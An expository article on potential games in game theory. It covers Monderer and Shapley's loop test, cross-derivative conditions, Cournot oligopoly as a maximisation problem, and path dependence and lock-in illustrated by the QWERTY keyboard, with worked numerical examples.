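# When the incentives of many agents follow a single potential function, and when they do not

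## Payoffs, incentives and the question of a common function

Game theory studies situations in which several agents each make a choice and each agent's payoff depends on everyone's choices, as when drivers pick routes or firms decide how much to produce. In some of these games, whenever an agent changes its choice to raise its own payoff, it also raises a single quantity shared by all the agents, even if none of them is trying to raise it. Game theorists call that quantity a potential, and a game that has one a potential game. In games without a potential, the agents may keep changing their choices in a cycle.

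A monopolist maximises its profit, and a competitive industry behaves as if it were maximising social welfare, even though every firm in it is selfish. In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) asked whether a market with only a few firms also behaves as if it were maximising something, and derived the conditions under which the firms' equilibrium exactly matches the solution of a single optimisation problem with a "fictitious" objective. This is useful in practice because one maximisation problem is far easier to solve than many interdependent ones.

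### Profiles, deviations and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of agents, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. A strategy profile is a choice of one strategy for each agent, and each agent's payoff function gives that agent's payoff at every profile.

A small road-sharing game in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) has all these elements. Three drivers, s, d1 and d2, each choose road 0 or road 1. Driver s loses 2 for every other driver on the same road. Driver d1 loses 1 if d2 is on the same road, and d2 then gains 1. In the profile where s takes road 0 and d1 and d2 take road 1, the payoffs to s, d1 and d2 are 0, −1 and 1.

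A unilateral deviation is a change of strategy by one agent while the others keep theirs. If d1 switches to road 0, d1's payoff rises from −1 to 0, a gain of 1. The switch also lowers s's payoff by 2, but only the mover's own payoff counts towards the gain.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no agent gains by a unilateral deviation, and it is "pure" if no agent randomises. The road-sharing game has no pure equilibrium, because d1 gains by leaving when the drivers share a road, and d2 gains by following when they are apart. It does have an equilibrium in which each driver tosses a fair coin. The lack of a pure equilibrium rules out a potential, because every potential game with finitely many agents and strategies has a pure equilibrium. The profile where the potential is highest is one, because anyone who gained by leaving it would push the potential higher still.

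Equilibrium depends only on how much each agent's payoff changes when it alone changes its action. If d1 gets a bonus of 10 whenever d2 drives on road 0, d1's payoff rises but its incentive to switch roads stays the same, because d1 cannot affect the bonus. Candogan and colleagues call such terms non-strategic and remove them. They represent the rest of the game as arrows between profiles, each labelled with the gain to the agent who deviates.

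### Incentives as a field

Strategies are often numbers that can vary smoothly, such as a price or a level of effort. An agent's incentive is then a slope, the rate at which its own payoff would rise if it raised its strategy slightly while all others stayed fixed. The incentive field is the collection of these slopes for every agent at every profile. Grassi (2026), in *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems*, uses the term broadly, with prices, penalties and norms among the examples, and notes that each agent experiences only its own entry.

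An incentive field is a vector field, a rule that attaches a list of numbers, or an arrow, to every point of a space. A gradient is a vector field that lists the slopes of a single function along each coordinate, and its arrow points in the direction in which the function increases fastest. *Conservative Vector Fields*, from Strang and Herman's calculus text, uses the function x² + 2y², whose gradient is (2x, 4y). At the point (1, 1) the gradient is (2, 4), so the function increases twice as fast with y as with x.

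An incentive field looks like a gradient, but each agent's entry is the slope of that agent's own payoff, so the entries come from different functions. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, a study of neural networks that learn by playing against each other, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) therefore see no reason to expect the combined entries to be the gradient of any single function. With only one agent, that agent's payoff is the potential function. Similarly, in calculus, a continuous function of one variable always has an antiderivative, but a continuous vector field need not have a potential function (Strang and Herman).

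### Two agents, two cases

Two agents choose numbers x1 and x2, say levels of effort. Their incentives are

g1 = a1 − x1 + m12·x2

g2 = a2 − x2 + m21·x1

The constants a1 and a2 are the agents' incentives to exert effort when neither is exerting any. The terms −x1 and −x2 reduce each agent's gain from further effort as its own effort rises. The coefficient m12 is the effect of agent 2's effort on agent 1's incentive, and m21 is the reverse effect. The simplest payoffs with these slopes are u1 = a1·x1 − x1²/2 + m12·x1·x2 for agent 1 and u2 = a2·x2 − x2²/2 + m21·x1·x2 for agent 2.

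Agent 1's incentive is zero at x1 = a1 + m12·x2. This is agent 1's best reply to x2, because agent 1 gains by doing more below that value and by doing less above it. *Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2014) lists investment, crime, public goods and oligopoly among the subjects that economists have modelled with linear best replies.

Case A sets m12 = m21 = 1/2. Each agent's effort makes the other's more worthwhile by the same amount, as with two partners whose work is complementary. Case B sets m12 = 1 and m21 = −1. Agent 1's best reply is a1 + x2, which rises with x2, and agent 2's best reply is a2 − x1, which falls as x1 rises. Agent 1 therefore pursues agent 2 as agent 2 moves away, much as d2 pursues d1 on the two roads.

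In both cases, a1 = a2 = 1 and the agents start at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. They take turns, each jumping to its best reply. For case A, let P(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1²/2 − x2²/2 + x1·x2/2.

| Move | Case A: (x1, x2) | P in case A | Case B: (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1) | 0.500 | (0, 1) |
| Agent 1 | (1.5, 1) | 1.625 | (2, 1) |
| Agent 2 | (1.5, 1.75) | 1.906 | (2, −1) |
| Agent 1 | (1.875, 1.75) | 1.977 | (0, −1) |
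| Agent 2 | (1.875, 1.9375) | 1.994 | (0, 1) |

In case A the agents approach the equilibrium (2, 2), where P reaches its maximum of 2. Each move raises P by exactly the mover's gain. Agent 1's first move, for example, adds 1.125 to both agent 1's payoff and P. In case B the agents return to their starting point, (0, 1), after four moves, although each move raises the mover's payoff by 2. No function of their actions can increase with all four moves, because its value at (0, 1) would have to be greater than itself.

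Case B has no potential. A potential's slope would have to equal g1 in x1 and g2 in x2. For the slope in x1 to equal g1, the function must be a1·x1 − x1²/2 + x1·x2, plus possibly a term that depends on x2 alone. Its slope in x2 is then x1, plus possibly a term that depends on x2 alone. But g2 contains −x1, and no term in x2 alone can turn x1 into −x1. In case A, the same procedure produces the term x1·x2/2, whose slope in x2 is x1/2, matching the x1 term in g2.

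The general reason is that, by Clairaut's theorem, the order in which one takes two slopes of a smooth function does not matter. The effect of x2 on the slope in x1 must equal the effect of x1 on the slope in x2, so a potential requires m12 = m21. The University of Oklahoma's handout *Vector Calculus* derives the condition from this theorem.

Case B still has a Nash equilibrium, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. If the agents adjust slowly and continuously in the direction of their incentives, they spiral into it, drawn in by the terms −x1 and −x2. Letcher and colleagues examine a game without those terms, in which one player tries to minimize the product xy and the other tries to maximize it. This is case B with the roles exchanged and only the pursuit and flight left. The players circle the equilibrium at the origin and never reach it.

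### Where the idea came from

The first potential of this kind came from research on road traffic. Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten began the work in 1951 at the Cowles Commission, an economics institute then in Chicago. RAND issued it as a report, *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, 1955), and Yale University Press published it as a book in 1956. A companion paper, *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network* (Beckmann and McGuire, 1955), explains the reasoning in words. Each driver takes traffic conditions as given, treating their own effect on them as zero, though all the drivers together create those conditions.

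In equilibrium no driver can save time by switching routes. Beckmann and colleagues showed that this traffic pattern also minimises a single function, so independent drivers behave as if they were minimising it together. According to *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004), the proof assumed that travel time on a road depends only on the traffic on that road. In the early 1970s Stella Dafermos relaxed this assumption, allowing traffic on one road to slow traffic on another, provided that the effect is equally strong in both directions, which is again the condition m12 = m21. Beckmann and colleagues noted in their 1956 book that equilibria in mechanics also solve minimisation problems, a fact that had prompted "some speculation about nature's grand design". More than a decade passed before other researchers noticed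 the book's results.

In 1973, Robert Rosenthal used a similar function to prove that games with finitely many players who share facilities such as roads have a pure equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley made the device a general concept in 1996, defining a potential as a function of the strategy profile whose change under any unilateral deviation equals the change in the deviator's payoff. Sandholm (2000), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, published in 2001, extended the concept to very large populations in which each individual is negligible. There the potential is a function of how many people use each strategy, and its gradient is the list of the strategies' payoffs. Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, also counts among the sources a 1988 book by Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund, who came to the subject from population genetics.

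### Potential, welfare and quantities that merely rise

The potential function P, which every agent's incentives follow, is usually different from welfare, the sum of all agents' payoffs. Case A is an example. When both agents choose the same number x, each gets a payoff of x, so they get 2 each at (2, 2) and would get 3 each at (3, 3). Welfare is higher at (3, 3), but P is lower there, 1.5 against 2. The agents would not stay at (3, 3), because either of them gains by lowering its own number to 2.5 while the other stays at 3.

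Suppose effort also causes a nuisance, so that agent 1 loses 2·x2 and agent 2 loses 2·x1. Neither agent can control the nuisance it suffers, so the incentives stay the same, and so do P and the equilibrium at (2, 2). But each agent now gets −2 there and would get 0 if both did nothing.

The traffic function also differs from welfare. For each road, it adds up the travel times drivers would face as traffic grew from nothing to its actual level, then sums over the roads. On a road where travel time equals the amount of traffic and the traffic is 10, that gives 50, while the drivers together spend 100. Sandholm notes that the potential of such a game is typically not proportional to total payoffs, so drivers whose choices increase the potential need not end up with efficient traffic. In TU Berlin's textbook chapter *Beckmann's mathematical programming formulation*, the author knows of no intuitive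 motivation for the function and remarks that "it just turns out that it works".

A quantity can also rise steadily without being a potential. The total distance that drivers have covered since a road opened never falls, but it has nothing to do with anyone's incentives. In case B, when the two agents adjust slowly, their distance from the equilibrium (1, 0) shrinks along every path. Closeness to equilibrium is therefore a Lyapunov function, which is a function that moves in one direction along every path of a given process. It is not a potential for case B, because at the profile (1, 1) agent 1 gains by raising x1, but doing so alone moves the pair further from the equilibrium. Whether closeness keeps rising also depends on how the agents adjust. In the table, where they take turns and jump, their distance from (1, 0) is the same after every move.

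## Exact potentials and the loop test

In case A, every move raised the function P by exactly as much as it raised the mover's own payoff. Monderer and Shapley made this match their definition. Let ui(a, o) stand for agent i's payoff when it plays a and the others play o. A function P of the strategy profile is an exact potential if

ui(b, o) − ui(a, o) = P(b, o) − P(a, o)

for every agent i, every pair of strategies a and b open to it, and every combination o of the others' strategies. The equation has to hold for deviations that lose as well as for those that gain, and at profiles where nobody would ever end up.

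Adding a constant to P changes none of these differences, so a game with one exact potential has infinitely many. Any two of them differ only by a constant, because a sequence of unilateral deviations connects any two profiles, and the definition fixes the change in P at every step.

### The loop theorem

Monderer and Shapley found a test for whether a game has an exact potential that needs only the payoffs. A loop is a sequence of unilateral deviations that returns to its start, and its loop sum is the total change in payoff, counting at each step only the agent who moves. An exact potential exists if and only if every loop sum is zero. It is enough to check loops of four deviations, in which one agent moves, another moves, the first moves back and the second moves back.

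One direction of the proof is short. If P exists, each mover's gain equals the change in P, and the changes in P around a closed path add up to zero.

For the other direction, suppose that every loop of four has a loop sum of zero. We can then build P much as *Potential games, path independence and Poisson's binomial distribution* (Sen, 2018) does. Pick a starting strategy for each agent, and let z be the profile in which all agents play their starting strategies. To get from z to another profile s, let the agents whose strategies differ at s switch one at a time, and add up their gains. If two agents who switch one after the other swap places in the order, the total changes only by the loop sum of the four-step loop between them, which is zero. Repeated swaps turn any order into any other, so all orders give the same total, which we call P(s).

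This P is an exact potential. If agent i switches last, P at (a, o) equals P at the profile where i still plays its starting strategy, plus i's gain from switching to a. The same holds for b, and subtracting the two equations gives the definition.

The argument works for any number of strategies and does not require continuous payoffs. Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy (2024), in *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games*, use the same route, changing one agent's strategy at a time, to write down the potential of games whose payoffs may be discontinuous. Loops of fewer than four steps always pass the test. Any agent that moves must also move back, so a loop of two or three steps has only one mover, and its gains sum to zero.

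Sen's example has three firms selling an indivisible good that costs nothing to make. Firms 1 and 2 can each make at most one unit and firm 3 at most two, and the price is 6 minus total output. Starting from zero output, firms 1 and 3 can enter in either order to reach the profile (1, 0, 2). If firm 1 enters first, it sells one unit at 5, and firm 3 then sells two units at 3, so the gains from entry add up to 11. If firm 3 enters first, it sells two units at 4, and firm 1 then sells one unit at 3, so the gains again add up to 11. The potential P is therefore 11 at (1, 0, 2) if it is 0 when nobody produces.

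### Two small games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the potential P is 0 when both cooperate, it is 2 when only one defects, because that agent gains 2 by defecting. P is 3 when both defect, because the second agent gains 1 by defecting too.

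In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A game with two agents and two strategies each has only one four-step loop to check.

| Step | Prisoner's dilemma, starting with both cooperating | Mover's gain | Matching pennies, starting with agent 1 on heads and agent 2 on tails | Mover's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
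| 1 | Agent 1 defects | 2 | Agent 1 turns to tails | 2 |
| 2 | Agent 2 defects | 1 | Agent 2 turns to heads | 2 |
| 3 | Agent 1 cooperates again | −1 | Agent 1 turns to heads | 2 |
| 4 | Agent 2 cooperates again | −2 | Agent 2 turns to tails | 2 |
| Loop sum | | 0 | | 8 |

Matching pennies therefore has no exact potential. Going round the other way gives −8.

The test depends on the units of the payoffs. If agent 2 in the prisoner's dilemma counts its payoffs in half-dollars and agent 1 in dollars, agent 2's gains double and the loop sum becomes 2 + 2 − 1 − 4 = −1. Both agents still defect, but the game no longer has an exact potential. It does have a weighted potential, which allows a separate scale for each agent.

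### A common term and a term the agent cannot affect

A game has an exact potential exactly when every agent's payoff splits into two parts,

ui = V + Wi,

where V is the same function for everyone and Wi depends only on what the others do. Given a potential P, subtract it from ui. When agent i alone changes its strategy, ui and P change by the same amount, so the remainder stays put and cannot depend on i's strategy. Conversely, if the payoffs split this way, Wi cancels out of every gain that agent i can make, and V is a potential. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, uses this form throughout. In *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games*, the two parts go by the names of coordination game and dummy game.

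The prisoner's dilemma shows that a game can have a potential and still involve considerable conflict. Subtracting P from agent 1's payoffs leaves 3 whenever agent 2 cooperates and −2 whenever agent 2 defects. An agent who defects raises P but also lowers the other agent's W term, which the other agent cannot affect, by 5. *Potential Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Yildiz, 2024), lists the prisoner's dilemma and oligopoly among the games in which agents deviate as though they shared a payoff function, despite considerable conflict. This is possible because the W terms can hold any amount of conflict without changing anybody's incentives.

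A term that depends only on the agent's own strategy doesn't rule out an exact potential either, because V can include it. If agent 1's strategy has cost c1, we can add −c1 to V. This also adds −c1 to agent 2's payoff, so we add c1 to W2 to cancel it, which is allowed because agent 2 cannot affect c1. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016) point out in *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* that one can ignore costs when testing for a potential if they are separable from benefits, as they often are in economic models.

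### Smooth payoffs

Suppose now that strategies are numbers in intervals and that payoffs have continuous second derivatives. Agent i moves from a to a′, agent j moves from b to b′, then i moves back and j moves back. The four gains add up to

loop sum = D(uj) − D(ui), where D(u) = u(a′, b′) − u(a′, b) − u(a, b′) + u(a, b).

D(u) is the amount by which j's move changes the effect of i's move on u. For smooth payoffs it equals the integral of the cross derivative ∂²u/∂xi∂xj over the rectangle that the loop encloses. The loop sum is therefore the integral, over that rectangle, of

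∂²uj/∂xi∂xj − ∂²ui/∂xi∂xj.

If the two cross derivatives are equal everywhere, all loops of four sum to zero and a potential exists. If they differ at some profile, one stays larger than the other throughout a small rectangle around it, and the loop round that rectangle does not sum to zero. This proves Monderer and Shapley's theorem for smooth payoffs, which says that a potential exists if and only if cross-effects are symmetric, so that for every pair of agents and at every profile, each agent's strategy has the same effect on the other's marginal payoff.

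When the condition holds, P is a line integral of the incentive field. Writing gi for agent i's incentive ∂ui/∂xi, and going in a straight line from a fixed profile z to x,

P(x) = ∫₀¹ Σi gi(z + t(x − z)) · (xi − zi) dt.

In case A, integrating from the origin gives the function P used in the table of moves, whichever path the integral follows.

In the linear example, the cross-effects are the constants m12 and m21, so the loop sum counterclockwise around any rectangle is (m21 − m12) times its area. In case A the sum is always zero, and in case B it is −2 for a square with sides of 1. For example, in case B with a1 = a2 = 1, starting at (0, 0), agent 1 gains 1/2 by moving to 1, agent 2 loses 1/2 by moving to 1, agent 1 loses 3/2 by returning to 0, and agent 2 loses 1/2 by returning to 0. When the agents in case B jumped to their best replies, they went clockwise around a square with sides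 of 2. Going clockwise reverses the sign, so the loop sum was 2 × 4 = 8, the total of their four gains of 2 each.

Strategies often have several components, such as a firm's price and its advertising budget. Arefizadeh and colleagues derive the condition for an exact potential in this case on convex sets, where the straight line between any two profiles stays inside the set. Each component of one agent's strategy must have symmetric cross-effects with each component of every other agent's strategy. Two components of the same agent's strategy need no check, since both incentives are slopes of the same payoff function.

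Contests fail the test. Two rivals spend s1 and s2 on winning a prize of value v, and agent 1 wins with probability s1/(s1 + s2). Agent 2's spending changes agent 1's marginal payoff by v(s1 − s2)/(s1 + s2)³, and agent 1's spending changes agent 2's by the same amount with the opposite sign. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that the signs are opposite throughout this class of contests, whatever the rivals' cost functions. When one rival spends more, the other has more reason to spend if it is ahead and less if it is behind, so the two are in a pursuit like that in case B.

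### What an oligopoly maximises

In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce and the market sets a single price for the total output Q. Suppose the price is A − bQ and firm i has a cost ci(qi), so that its profit is (A − bQ)·qi − ci(qi). One more unit from firm j lowers firm i's marginal profit by b, and one more from firm i lowers firm j's by b. The cross-effects are symmetric whatever the costs, and the potential is

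P = A·Q − b·Σ qi² − b·Σ qi·qj − Σ ci(qi),

where the sum of qi·qj runs over all pairs of firms, each pair counted once.

This gives an explicit answer to Slade's question about the objective that an oligopoly maximises without any firm intending it. Let all firms have the same constant cost per unit, and let the price minus that cost be 12 − Q. The potential then becomes

P = 12Q − Q²/2 − (Σ qi²)/2.

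The first two terms are the total surplus of consumers and firms. The last term is a penalty that is larger when a few large firms produce most of the output. With one firm, Σ qi² equals Q², so P is the monopolist's profit and output is 6. Two firms produce 4 each, and eleven firms produce 1 each. As the number of firms grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero and total output approaches 12, the level that maximises total surplus. With two firms, P is neither industry profit nor total surplus. Maximising industry profit alone would give a total output of 6, however many firms there are.

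The result depends on demand being linear. For a curved price function p(Q), firm j's output changes firm i's marginal profit at the rate p′(Q) + qi·p″(Q). When p″ is not zero, the two firms' effects on each other are equal only where they produce the same amount, so there is no exact potential.

Price competition, also on Yildiz's list, may or may not have an exact potential. If firm i sells 10 − pi + pj/2 units at no cost, a one-unit increase in either firm's price raises the other's marginal profit by 1/2, so a potential exists. Suppose instead that a single customer buys one unit from the cheaper firm. Firm 1 charges 8 and firm 2 charges 5. Firm 1 cuts its price to 4 and gains 4. Firm 2, which now sells nothing, raises its price to 9 and gains nothing. Firm 1 returns to 8 and gains another 4, and firm 2 returns to 5 and gains 5. The gains sum to 13, and one loop with a nonzero sum rules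 out an exact potential.

### Equilibrium and improving moves

Any profile that maximizes P is a pure Nash equilibrium, and a finite game always has such a profile. With infinitely many strategies, P may have no maximum. For example, if a single agent can name any number and receives that number as its payoff, the game has a potential but no equilibrium. If each agent chooses from a closed, bounded interval and payoffs are continuous, then P is also continuous and has a maximum.

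An equilibrium need not be a maximum of P, because it only requires that no agent can gain by moving alone. In the linear example, let m12 = m21 = 2 and a1 = a2 = 1. The profile (−1, −1) is an equilibrium because −1 is each agent's best reply to −1. P is −1 there and −0.75 at (−0.5, −0.5), but the agents can reach that higher point in one step only if both move. If something nudges both to −0.9, each has an incentive of +0.1 to go further up, so they move away from the equilibrium. Slade showed that equilibria that are not maxima of the fictitious objective are unstable except in special cases.

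Monderer and Shapley also showed that agents in a finite game can reach a pure equilibrium without knowing P. Suppose that the agents move one at a time, in any order, and that each move raises the mover's payoff, though it need not be the mover's best reply. Every move then raises P, so the agents never visit a profile twice, and the sequence must end. It can only end where no agent has an improving move left, which is a pure equilibrium. The fact that every such sequence ends is called the finite improvement property. Sen's three firms have 12 profiles between them, so they can make at most 11 improving moves in a row.

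The agents do have to take turns. Two people who want to be on the same side of a corridor can miss each other forever if they always step across at the same moment, even though their game has a potential. With infinitely many strategies, agents can also keep making smaller and smaller improvements without end, as in case A, where they get closer and closer to (2, 2). But P starts at 0.5 there and never exceeds 2, so agents who move only for a gain of at least 0.01 will make at most 150 moves.

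The finite improvement property holds as long as P rises with every gain, even if by a different amount, so it also holds in many games that have no exact potential.

### Cheaper tests

Checking every loop of four takes a lot of work when agents have many strategies. Hino (2011) showed that it is enough to number each agent's strategies in any order and check only the loops in which both agents move between neighbouring numbers. A larger loop divides into these small ones, like a rectangle into tiles, and the gains along the shared edges cancel. Hino's condition is the finite counterpart of symmetric cross-effects, with a loop between neighbours in place of a cross derivative at a point.

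With two agents, the test needs only the table of differences r = u2 − u1. In *On Potential Equations of Finite Games*, Liu and Zhu (2015) write the condition for each loop of four as r(i, j) − r(i′, j) − r(i, j′) + r(i′, j′) = 0, and show that it is enough to check the loops where i′ is the last row and j′ is the last column. A game with more agents has a potential exactly when every two-agent game formed by fixing the other agents' actions has one, because only two agents move in a loop of four.

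Sandholm's test uses averages instead of loops. In a two-agent game, it subtracts from each entry of agent 1's payoff table the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds back the average of the whole table. This removes everything that depends on one agent's choice alone and leaves only the interaction. The same is done for agent 2, and the game has a potential if and only if the two resulting tables are identical. In the prisoner's dilemma, both tables have −0.25 where the agents do the same thing and 0.25 where they differ. In matching pennies, all the averages are zero, so the resulting tables are the original payoff tables, and one is the negative of the other. With more than two agents, the two tables must match for every pair of agents and every combination of the others' strategies.

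Hwang and Rey-Bellet replaced the averages with integrals, which extends the test to intervals of strategies. Unlike the cross-derivative test, theirs also covers payoffs that jump, as they do in auctions or when customers all buy from the cheapest seller. For two agents, their test requires a function of two variables to be zero everywhere, while the loop test requires the same of a function of four. With n points to check for each variable, that is on the order of n² equations instead of n⁴. Hwang and Rey-Bellet acknowledge that the integrals can be hard to evaluate, so the cross-derivative test is easier when the payoffs have the necessary derivatives.

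The number of equations for three agents with ten strategies each shows the size of the savings:

| Method | Equations to check |
|---|---|
| Every loop of four (Monderer and Shapley) | 60,750 |
| Loops between neighbouring strategies (Hino) | 2,430 |
| Payoffs with averages removed (Sandholm) | 2,430 |
| Building P from one profile and checking the rest (Sen) | 1,701 |

Testing a game with three agents and ten strategies each for an exact potential takes at least 1,701 independent linear equations. The game has 3,000 payoffs, one for each agent at each of 1,000 profiles. If it has a potential, the common term V takes 1,000 numbers and each agent's W takes 100. One of these 1,300 numbers is redundant, because moving a constant from V to all the W terms leaves the payoffs unchanged. That leaves 1,299 free numbers and therefore 1,701 constraints, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous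 distribution almost never have an exact potential. Games that have one do so because of some structure in the situation, such as the single market price in Cournot competition.

Sandholm notes that building a candidate for P means storing its value at every profile. In practice he prefers Hino's loops, which use more equations but need little storage or preparation.

### Payoffs as shares

Ui (2000), in *A Shapley value representation of potential games*, characterised these games using cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members produce together. A cooperative game assigns a worth to every coalition of agents. The Shapley value gives each agent the average amount it adds to a coalition's worth by joining, over all the orders in which the agents could join. Ui proved that a game has an exact potential if and only if its payoffs at each profile are the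 Shapley value of a cooperative game belonging to that profile.

Sandholm restates the theorem in a form that is easier to use. Each group of agents has a function that depends only on its members' strategies. An agent's payoff is the sum of the functions for the groups it belongs to, and P is the sum of the functions for all groups. In case A, the function for agent 1 alone is x1 − x1²/2, the function for agent 2 alone is x2 − x2²/2, and the function for the pair is x1·x2/2. The pair's function is part of both agents' payoffs, but P counts it only once.

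The prisoner's dilemma fits too, with less obvious functions. Each agent's own action adds −3 to its payoff if it cooperates and 2 if it defects. The pair adds 6, 3 or −1 to each member's payoff when none, one or both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 + 3 = 5 and its partner gets −3 + 3 = 0, which match the game's payoffs. P is then 2 − 3 + 3 = 2.

This construction explains why the word "potential" occurs in both fields. In *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, Hart and Mas-Colell had shown that there is exactly one function of cooperative games, which they called the potential, for which the agents' marginal contributions always add up to the worth of the whole group. They also showed that these contributions are the agents' Shapley values. The potential of the cooperative game that belongs to a profile equals P at that profile.

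Sandholm points out that Ui's form has a weakness as a test, because the payoffs do not determine the group functions uniquely and the theorem gives no method for finding them. The form is more useful for building games. Sen mentions engineers who assign payoffs to wireless access points that choose their own channels, and who want the resulting game to have a potential. With Ui's form, they can choose any functions for the groups and set each access point's payoff to the sum of the functions for its own groups. The game then has a potential, and they don't need to test for one.

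## Two meanings of path dependence

In a game with an exact potential, the movers' gains add up to the same total along every route from one profile to another. In any other game, some pair of profiles has two routes with different totals, and mathematicians call such a total path-dependent. Economists and historians, however, usually use the term for a process whose final outcome depends on what happened along the way.

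Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Suppose there are two drivers, and each gets 1 if they drive on the same side and 0 if they don't. This shared payoff is an exact potential for the game. Suppose also that driver 1 starts on the left and driver 2 on the right. If driver 1 switches first, both end up on the right, and if driver 2 switches first, both end up on the left. In either case, neither moves again. The gain is 1 either way, but the order of moves decides which side they drive on.

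### Keyboards and competing technologies

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, including chance ones, can strongly influence its outcome. His example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine around 1870 to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington began producing it after 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 machines with this layout. Rival machines without typebars did not jam, and some had a layout called "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

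Touch typing arrived late in the 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's layout. This gave typists a reason to learn the layout most offices owned, and offices a reason to buy machines most typists could use. Retraining a typist was expensive, while fitting a machine with different keys was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option. David calls this "lock-in".

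Arthur's model shows how lock-in can happen by chance. Agents arrive one at a time, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half of the agents prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose that an agent's favourite is worth 3.5 more to it than the alternative, and that every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. An agent then takes its favourite unless the other technology is at least 4 adopters ahead. Until that happens, A's lead over B goes up or down by one with equal probability with each arrival. One technology gets 4 adopters ahead after 16 arrivals on average, and from then on every agent chooses it.

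An observer who knows all the payoffs but not the order of arrival can predict that one technology will take over, but not which one. If the agents who prefer B value it only 1.5 more than A, they choose A once it is 2 adopters ahead, and A takes over with probability 2/3, so the observer still can't be certain of the winner. If each earlier adopter instead subtracts 1 from a technology's value, as when a growing industry bids up the price of its inputs, agents turn to whichever technology has fallen too far behind, and the market shares approach one half each in almost any order of arrival. Arthur calls such a process ergodic, meaning that different sequences of small events almost certainly lead to the same market shares.

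Lock-in does not require route-dependent gains. In Arthur's model, adopters benefit only from those who adopted before them. Suppose instead that any two users of the same technology add 1 to each other's payoff, whoever came first. The game then has an exact potential, equal to the sum of the agents' own tastes for the technologies they chose plus the number of pairs who chose the same one. Agents are locked in when no single switch would raise this potential, even if a joint switch would.

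Whether lock-in does harm is a separate question. David uses the QWERTY keyboard as an example of standardisation on "the wrong system". He cites US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the history and the theory in a series of articles, which Lewin reviews in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (2001). Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) sides with the critics and cites a 2009 laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of such lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

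That evidence counts against harmful lock-in, but history can also determine which of two equally good options prevails. Arthur mentions a fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550. Neither direction is better for telling the time. A bad outcome can also arise without any accident of history. Suppose all agents are alike, and A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth 8 plus 3 for each. The first agent chooses A, and so does everyone after it, whatever the order of arrival. Had they all chosen B, everyone from the third agent onwards would have been better off.

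### Four combinations

The two drivers' game and case A of the linear example both have a potential, but history matters only for the drivers. In case A, P has a single peak at (2, 2), and the agents approach it from any starting point and in any order, as long as both keep moving to their best replies.

Case B has no potential, because the gains in going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) add up to 0 if agent 1 moves first and to 2 if agent 2 moves first. Yet if both agents adjust slowly and continuously, they spiral into (1, 0) wherever they start.

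Only the payoffs determine whether the agents' gains depend on the route they take, but the outcome also depends on how the agents respond to those payoffs. For example, if they take turns and jump to their best replies, they go round a square whose size depends on where they started.

The following game has both route-dependent gains and several resting points. Three colleagues, agents 1, 2 and 3, each choose keyboard Q or keyboard D. Each likes to match both of the others, but values one match more. Agent 1 gets 2 for matching agent 2 and 1 for matching agent 3. Agent 2 gets 2 for matching agent 3 and 1 for matching agent 1. Agent 3 gets 2 for matching agent 1 and 1 for matching agent 2. Everyone choosing Q is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing D.

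Agents 1 and 2 start on Q and agent 3 on D. If agent 3 moves first, it joins the others on Q and they all stay there. If agent 2 moves first to match agent 3, and agent 1 then follows, all three end up on D. They can also switch in the order 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. Each switch raises the mover's payoff by 1, because it gives up a match worth 1 for a match worth 2. After six switches the agents are back where they started, and the loop sum is 6.

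| Game | Total gain between two profiles | Where the agents end up |
|---|---|---|
| Two drivers | The same by every route | Left or right, depending on who moves first |
| Case A | The same by every route | (2, 2) from every start |
| Case B, adjusting slowly | Depends on the route | (1, 0) from every start |
| Three colleagues | Depends on the route | All on Q, all on D or endless switching, depending on the order of moves |

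Market lock-in is therefore not evidence that the participants' incentives lack a potential. Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, a commentary on the 1989 version of Arthur's model, also distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions. The two drivers illustrate the distinction, since they reach different outcomes from the same start.

### What a price rise costs consumers

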